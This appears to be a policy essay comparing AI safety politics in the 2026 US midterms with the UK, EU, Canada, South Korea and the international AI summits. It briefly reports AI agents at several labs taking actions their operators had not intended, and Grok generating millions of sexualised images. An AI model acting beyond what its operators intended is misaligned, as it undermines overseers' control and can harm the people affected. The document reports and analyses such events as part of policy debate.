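Overall win rates are a poor measure of what such money achieves. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Its losses are a poor measure too, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans regardless of AI money, and Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million.

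### Data centers in the campaign

Candidates who discussed AI focused mainly on data centers, which many voters blamed for higher electricity bills. The advertising firm AdImpact tallied spending on data center ads for NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) and later for Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Total | For Democrats | For Republicans |
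|---|---|---|---|
| January to August | $45 million | $21 million (47%) | $22 million (49%) |
| General election, to late October | $173 million | $140 million (81%) | $28 million (16%) |

The two counts may overlap and may not cover the same races, but that can't explain so large a change. The parties had been spending equally on the issue before Democrats came to dominate it. Republican candidates who mentioned data centers in their ads usually attacked them, as Democrats did, and AdImpact could not find one ad that made an openly positive case for them. Trump defended the industry, while Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called for restrictions.

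Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) used a wider count and found paid messages about AI or holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two ads about "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. Some estimates put the value of these messages at about $60 million, which is hard to reconcile with AdImpact's much larger figure for data centers alone. Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, and it counted ads from Democrats and their allies. Most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI.

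On election day, Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the following days, according to Smith, which suggests investors expected the new Congress to be harder on the industry.

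### A headline issue or a minor one?

Published accounts of AI's role in the campaign seem to conflict. Smith wrote that AI was rarely the headline issue. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win key races, and Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country".

Exit polls support parts of both accounts. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. If each voter chose one issue, only about 3 in 10 chose anything else, including immigration, healthcare, the war and AI. NBC's exit polls also put economic concerns first (Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026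 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centers a major factor when CBS asked about them specifically. These results are compatible, since voters could call data centers a major factor and still name another issue as the most important.

CBS also found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. That does not mean the issue won votes. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 53 vote Democratic and 47 Republican for reasons unrelated to AI, and that 80 percent of the Democratic voters and 60 percent of the Republican ones oppose data centers:

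- opponents who vote Democratic: 0.80 × 53 ≈ 42
- opponents who vote Republican: 0.60 × 47 ≈ 28

Democrats would win 60 percent of the opponents of a local data center without anyone changing sides. In the actual election, most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted overwhelmingly Republican.

A fairer test would check whether Democrats gained more in districts with planned data centers than in similar districts without them. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about AI safety. The ballot measures are the best direct evidence of what voters wanted, because they separated the question from candidates and parties, but they were about data center buildings. A person could vote no because of electricity bills, water use, noise, lost jobs or fear of the technology itself. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in a commentary in Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections*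 coverage that fear of the technology mattered most and that voters want a pause on AI. The surveys do show wide support for slowing down, but the election results cannot establish that this support decided any race, because prices, the Iran war and opinions of Trump favored the same side.

### Does the money scare other candidates?

A super PAC may be able to influence AI policy without winning many races. Leading the Future's stated mission is to oppose policies that hold back innovation "and those who support that agenda". White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would hardly change federal law, and that the networks were really "sending a message to other candidates". If the message works, legislators who privately favor strict rules will avoid the subject, and their silence will look like inattention.

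The threat can be effective even if it is seldom carried out. Suppose a House member thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill brings a 1 in 20 chance of an $8 million campaign like the one against Bores:

0.05 × $8 million = $400,000

The expected cost is then slightly more than the price of the Gober ad, and hundreds of members could make the same calculation after a single race.

The model for this was Fairshake, which claimed credit for the 2024 defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that these groups get much of their leverage from legislators' fear of them, and that results like this have weakened that leverage.

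Deterrence is difficult to prove because a legislator who keeps quiet out of fear looks the same as one who has no interest in AI. One way to tell them apart is to compare legislators before and after their primaries. Texas and Illinois held their primaries in March and New York in June, so in the spring some members had already won theirs while others still faced one. If fear of AI money mattered, members with a primary ahead should have sponsored fewer strict AI bills than similar members who were past theirs, and should have caught up afterwards. Interviews with staff who had dropped a bill would also help.

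Public events in 2026 suggest that any deterrent effect was limited. Lasher ran on AI safety in the race that was meant as a warning, and members of both parties introduced frontier AI bills in the months after it. Industry support also became a liability in some races. In North Carolina's 1st District, an ad attacked candidate Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. But most of the campaigns that Tech Oversight counted were attacking data centers and billionaires, which a candidate can do without addressing the questions Leading the Future cares about most, such as licensing frontier models and overriding state laws.

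### What the new majority says it will do

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes plans that several members have announced since the election. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Sanders has gone further, declaring a national emergency over AI and calling for a pause on advanced systems.

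In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-wrote the House "kill switch" bill. Whitesides wants "targeted solutions" rather than a ban on AI or no action at all. Members who want a pause and members who want targeted rules will have to agree on the text of a bill before they can send it to Trump.

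These are individual members' plans, and party leaders will decide which ones get legislative time. The campaign gave those leaders a stronger reason to act on electricity bills than on frontier models, because most of the ads promised to address electricity bills. A law on data center costs could satisfy many of the voters who opposed the industry without changing how models are tested.

The industry also influences Congress through lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on it in 2025, about as much as the two super PAC networks spent in the 2026 primaries. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, said in December that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. He said he did not think Congress would ever act against its funders.

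## Other countries: does AI safety lose priority without US-style polarisation?

In the United States, party conflict over AI, a new president and a large increase in industry money arrived within about two years of each other, so we cannot separate their effects using the American record alone. Other democracies also promised AI rules in the early 2020s, and several later delayed or dropped them, although their parties fought over AI much less. If safety lost priority there too, then it can lose priority without polarisation, although polarisation could still have made the loss worse in Washington.

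Laws are only one measure of priority. A government can shelve a bill while spending more on testing, as Britain has done.

### The British bill that never appeared

Britain's Conservative government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*.

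Support for a law extended beyond Labour. Before the election, the cross-party science committee of the House of Commons said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI regulation in the UK*. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill on AI (one without government sponsorship), which had reached the Commons when the election stopped it.

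Labour then won 411 of the 650 Commons seats. A British government with a majority can pass laws more easily than an American president can. It controls most of the Commons timetable and faces no filibuster there, and by convention the Lords do not vote down bills that carry out manifesto promises.

Ministers still did not introduce the bill. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the session, they promised to regulate the most powerful AI but named no bill. The law firm HSF Kramer records that the technology secretary later expected one in the following session, a delay of at least a year. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* listed bills to nationalise steelmaking and for a northern railway,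 so Parliament evidently had time for large laws and ministers preferred to spend it on other subjects.

Their reasons for the delay kept changing. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "speculate on legislation" and argued that the vast majority of AI systems need regulation only at the point of use (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This argument did not address the few companies at the frontier, which the manifesto had singled out. By October, Narayan was refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

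John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. Developers may train models on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. Breese also describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A company can therefore train a model abroad, and British copyright law would do little to make it safe for British users.

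Four days after Breese's article, the minister sounded more willing to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that "we will legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier child labor laws had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison supports only half of the government's policy, because the first four inspectors had laws to enforce and Britain's AI testers have none.

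### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other government programs. Kyle also gave the institute a new team to work on criminal misuse and told it to test models from any country, whether open or closed.

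The name change resembles the one that turned the American institute into CAISI four months later, but Kyle did not present it as a move towards innovation. The letter ended with a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained part of the institute's work. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, still called the new name "not helpful".

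Attention to accidents and loss of control did not decline in Britain, although one prediction drawn from agenda theory is that it should if AI becomes mainly a security subject. By November 2026 the institute was briefing the prime minister on AI systems that might improve themselves without human direction.

### The institute's budget

| Date | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's own figure, undated | £66 million a year | AI Security Institute |
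| June 2025 | £240 million from the Spending Review | Civil Service World |
| October 2026 | additional £120 million from the Budget | Hürriyet Daily News |

The AI Security Institute also reports more than 100 technical staff.

Whether the 2025 settlement raised the budget is less clear than the large figure suggests. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million came from £2 billion for the government's plan to promote AI, a share of 12 percent. That review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four:

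- over three years: 240 ÷ 3 = £80 million a year
- over four years: 240 ÷ 4 = £60 million a year

The first would be a rise of about a fifth from £66 million, and the second a small cut. If the institute spends the £120 million reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* over the same period, funding would rise either way, because even the four-year average would be £90 million.

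The government has also funded areas close to AI safety, including £100 million in the October package for a laboratory on AI and biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as a way to bring AI's benefits to "every postcode" as well as to counter threats. Safety spending in Britain thus grew as part of a policy for economic growth. Measured by spending, safety rose in priority during the same two years in which the promised law disappeared.

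### Britain in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself took actions their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. The government therefore pointed to new guidance, a cybersecurity bill and £115 million from the defense budget for two programs, one on biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents. If ordinary precautions would have been enough, ministers had less reason to propose a new law for AI developers.

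Members of Parliament had been asking for more. In December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members cannot vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member, asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, since testing before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

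The most detailed proposals came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It identified ten gaps in British policy. For example, no law gives the government access to models, makes companies report incidents or lets anyone halt a dangerous release. The committee noted that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about safety. It recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

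Twelve days later Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in 2026, warned of a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would lead himself, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact, including human control and independent checks on developers. At home, the government asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help. It also promised to pass the cybersecurity bill, which covers essential services and data centers.

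A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, probably carried out with AI tools, had given the warning more force. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, describes a major shift in tone, because Burnham had earlier needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. But Khan also reports that Labour still would not commit to new laws.

Neither inattention nor deadlock explains why Labour kept postponing the bill. AI safety had the prime minister's attention, a growing budget and a cross-party committee's recommendations, and the government's majority was large enough to pass a bill with its own votes. Labour never announced that it had given up its manifesto promise, but repeatedly postponing a bill it had the votes to pass comes close to rejecting it.

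### The European Union

The European Union did pass an AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The main center-right, center-left and liberal groups together held about 420 seats, so at least 100 of the yes votes came from other groups. A majority that large makes a left–right divide over the whole Act unlikely.

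The Act's strictest duties fall on two kinds of AI. "High-risk" systems are those used in settings such as hiring, credit and machinery, where a mistake can hurt someone even if the software is simple. General-purpose models, which include frontier AI, have a separate chapter that member governments and the Parliament added to the Commission's draft, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

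The politics of growth changed. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, named heavy regulation as one reason Europe was falling behind in technology. A year later the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported that the deal weakened some duties for industry and postponed others, while adding a ban on AI tools for making sexualised deepfakes. The Parliament approved the deal in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the governments' final approval at the end of that month.

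Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, and the whole Act will not be in force until 2028. The directly applicable high-risk rules no longer cover machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The Commission has until August 2028 to write safeguards for such equipment into separate machinery rules. Until then, manufacturers can follow technical standards, but these create no legal protection.

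The stated aim of the changes, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), was to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mostly gave itself more time.

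It is harder to say what the parties wanted. After the 2024 elections, the center-right could form a majority either with the center-left and liberals or with groups further to the right, and the Parliament's approval alone does not show which of them supplied the votes. A vote count by party group would show whether the broad agreement of 2024 had survived.

The omnibus's main delays were to rules on hiring software, credit scoring and machines. It left the core duties for frontier developers in place, so it was a smaller retreat on AI safety, meaning the prevention of harm from the most capable models, than the headlines suggested.

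### Canada

Canada's AI bill ran out of time before it could pass. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. After ChatGPT appeared, the government proposed amendments to also cover general-purpose systems, so a House of Commons committee had to study a text that was still changing. The bill was with that committee from April 2023 until January 2025.

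On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced plans to resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the government's unfinished bills. His reasons had nothing to do with AI: the Liberals were far behind in the polls, the finance minister had resigned three weeks before, and the party needed time to choose a new leader.

Mark Carney's Liberals could have reintroduced the AI act after winning the April 2025 election, but they had not done so by the end of the year. Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said early on that the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. So although the bill died in January because of the leadership crisis, nothing replaced it in 2025 because of the new government's priorities. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, survived the change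 of prime minister.

Canada is an imperfect example of a country without party conflict. The Liberals had no majority, and opposition parties criticised the AI act as vague and rushed. From September 2024, an unrelated dispute over government documents also blocked most business on the House floor. Party conflict therefore used up legislative time, even though the parties had not divided over AI safety itself.

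### South Korea

South Korea passed an AI law during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Legislators overturned it within hours and impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1. The law has been in force since January 2026, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

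The act requires developers of very large models to assess and manage risks, and it commits the government to supporting the AI industry. This combination gave each party a reason to vote for it. Heninger found that South Korea's parties fought hard in general but very little over the environment, and AI seems to have been a similar exception. Evidently, intense polarisation doesn't have to stop an AI law if the parties haven't taken opposite sides on AI itself.

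### The summits, 2023 to 2026

International meetings on AI moved away from safety over the same period, as their titles suggest.

| Place and date | Title | Main subjects | Signatories of the main declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusion | 10 countries and the EU |
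| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public services, work, sustainability | About 60, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development and access to AI | More than 80, including the US and UK |

At Bletchley, the United States, China and other governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits. The Paris declaration had far more signatories but contained much less about such dangers.

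The hosts' own interests explain the change better than party politics does, because the host government largely sets the agenda. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. A wider membership also pushes the agenda towards subjects that matter to every country, and few of the 80 signatories in New Delhi have a frontier developer to regulate. The change also began before the Trump administration, since France had chosen its summit's title before the American election of November 2024.

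Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, but gave different reasons. Vice President Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Some safety work continued under the new titles. In New Delhi, British ministers announced new backing for the AI Security Institute's program on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended. The program by then had more than £27 million available for about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

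### Polarisation, competition or Washington?

| Case | Outcome for binding rules | Party conflict over AI | Economic reasons given | American pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Frontier bill never introduced | Low | Some | Possible from 2025 |
| European Union | High-risk duties delayed, frontier duties kept | Low in 2024, less clear in 2026 | Strong | Possible from 2025 |
| Canada | Bill lapsed, no replacement in 2025 | Moderate | Strong, after the lapse | Not a direct cause of the lapse |
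| South Korea | Law passed and in force | Low | Built into the law | No sign of it |

Party polarisation is a poor general explanation, because a safety law can lose its place on the agenda without it. Britain is the clearest example. Its government had a large majority but failed to introduce a bill that members of other parties also wanted.

Winning office may matter more than party conflict. Labour promised binding rules before it won power and hesitated afterwards, which fits Chueri and Törnberg's finding that opposition parties were cautious and governing parties more enthusiastic. But the British government also learned a lot about AI and about its own dependence on foreign companies during those two years, so being in office may not explain the hesitation.

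Economic competition fits more of the cases, though governments drew different conclusions from it. South Korea faces at least as much competition as Canada and still passed a law. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output, then argued that the country would get those gains only if people trusted the technology.

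Costs to domestic companies may explain the EU's choices better than a general wish to compete. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, which would have fallen on thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. It kept its duties on frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies and affect only a few European developers, such as Mistral. This explanation resembles the argument that industry interests, not alliances, made American climate policy contentious.

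Pressure from Washington is a plausible reason why AI bills stalled in Britain and Canada, but it started too late to be the whole explanation. Labour left its bill out of the King's Speech in July 2024, four months before Trump's election. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before his inauguration, although his tariff threats had already added to the crisis in Trudeau's government. The evidence of US pressure is stronger after Trump took office. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed their bill to align with his administration. That June, Canada dropped a tax on digital services within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it, which shows how quickly such pressure can work.

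American pressure does not seem to have been decisive, though. If it had been, European governments should first have given up the rules that American companies disliked most, but the EU kept its duties on frontier developers. Both the EU and Britain also acted against AI tools that make sexualised images after the scandal over Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, had been one of Trump's most prominent allies. Theories of focusing events predict that governments will act when a harm has visible victims, as this one did.

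Foreign control of the technology may discourage a national law even without any threat. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most of the advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain's institute depends on those companies for early access to their models, and ministers might fear that a strict law would make them less cooperative. That would help explain why Burnham put so much effort into an international agreement and so little into a bill, but this is an inference from the government's behavior, and the government has not given it as a reason.

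### What a few cases can support

Even a few countries can help test the claim that AI safety loses priority only where there is US-style polarisation, since one clear exception is enough to disprove that claim. They cannot show how much polarisation contributes where it exists, because they also differ from the United States in their electoral systems, executive powers and the size of their AI industries, any of which could explain a different result.

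These countries are also not independent of one another. Their ministers attended the same summits, dealt with the same few companies and watched the same change of government in Washington. Alarm about AI was unusually high in 2023, so the commitment of governments that made bold promises that year was likely to weaken a little whatever happened next. A fairer study would cover all 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration, including those that had promised little, and record each party's position before looking at what happened to the rules.

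Even the British counterexample depends on untested cross-party agreement. British parties have never had to vote on a government bill to regulate frontier AI, and a bill with fines and a power to stop releases might divide them. Members of the US House task force signed a joint report in 2024 but split when they had to write a law.
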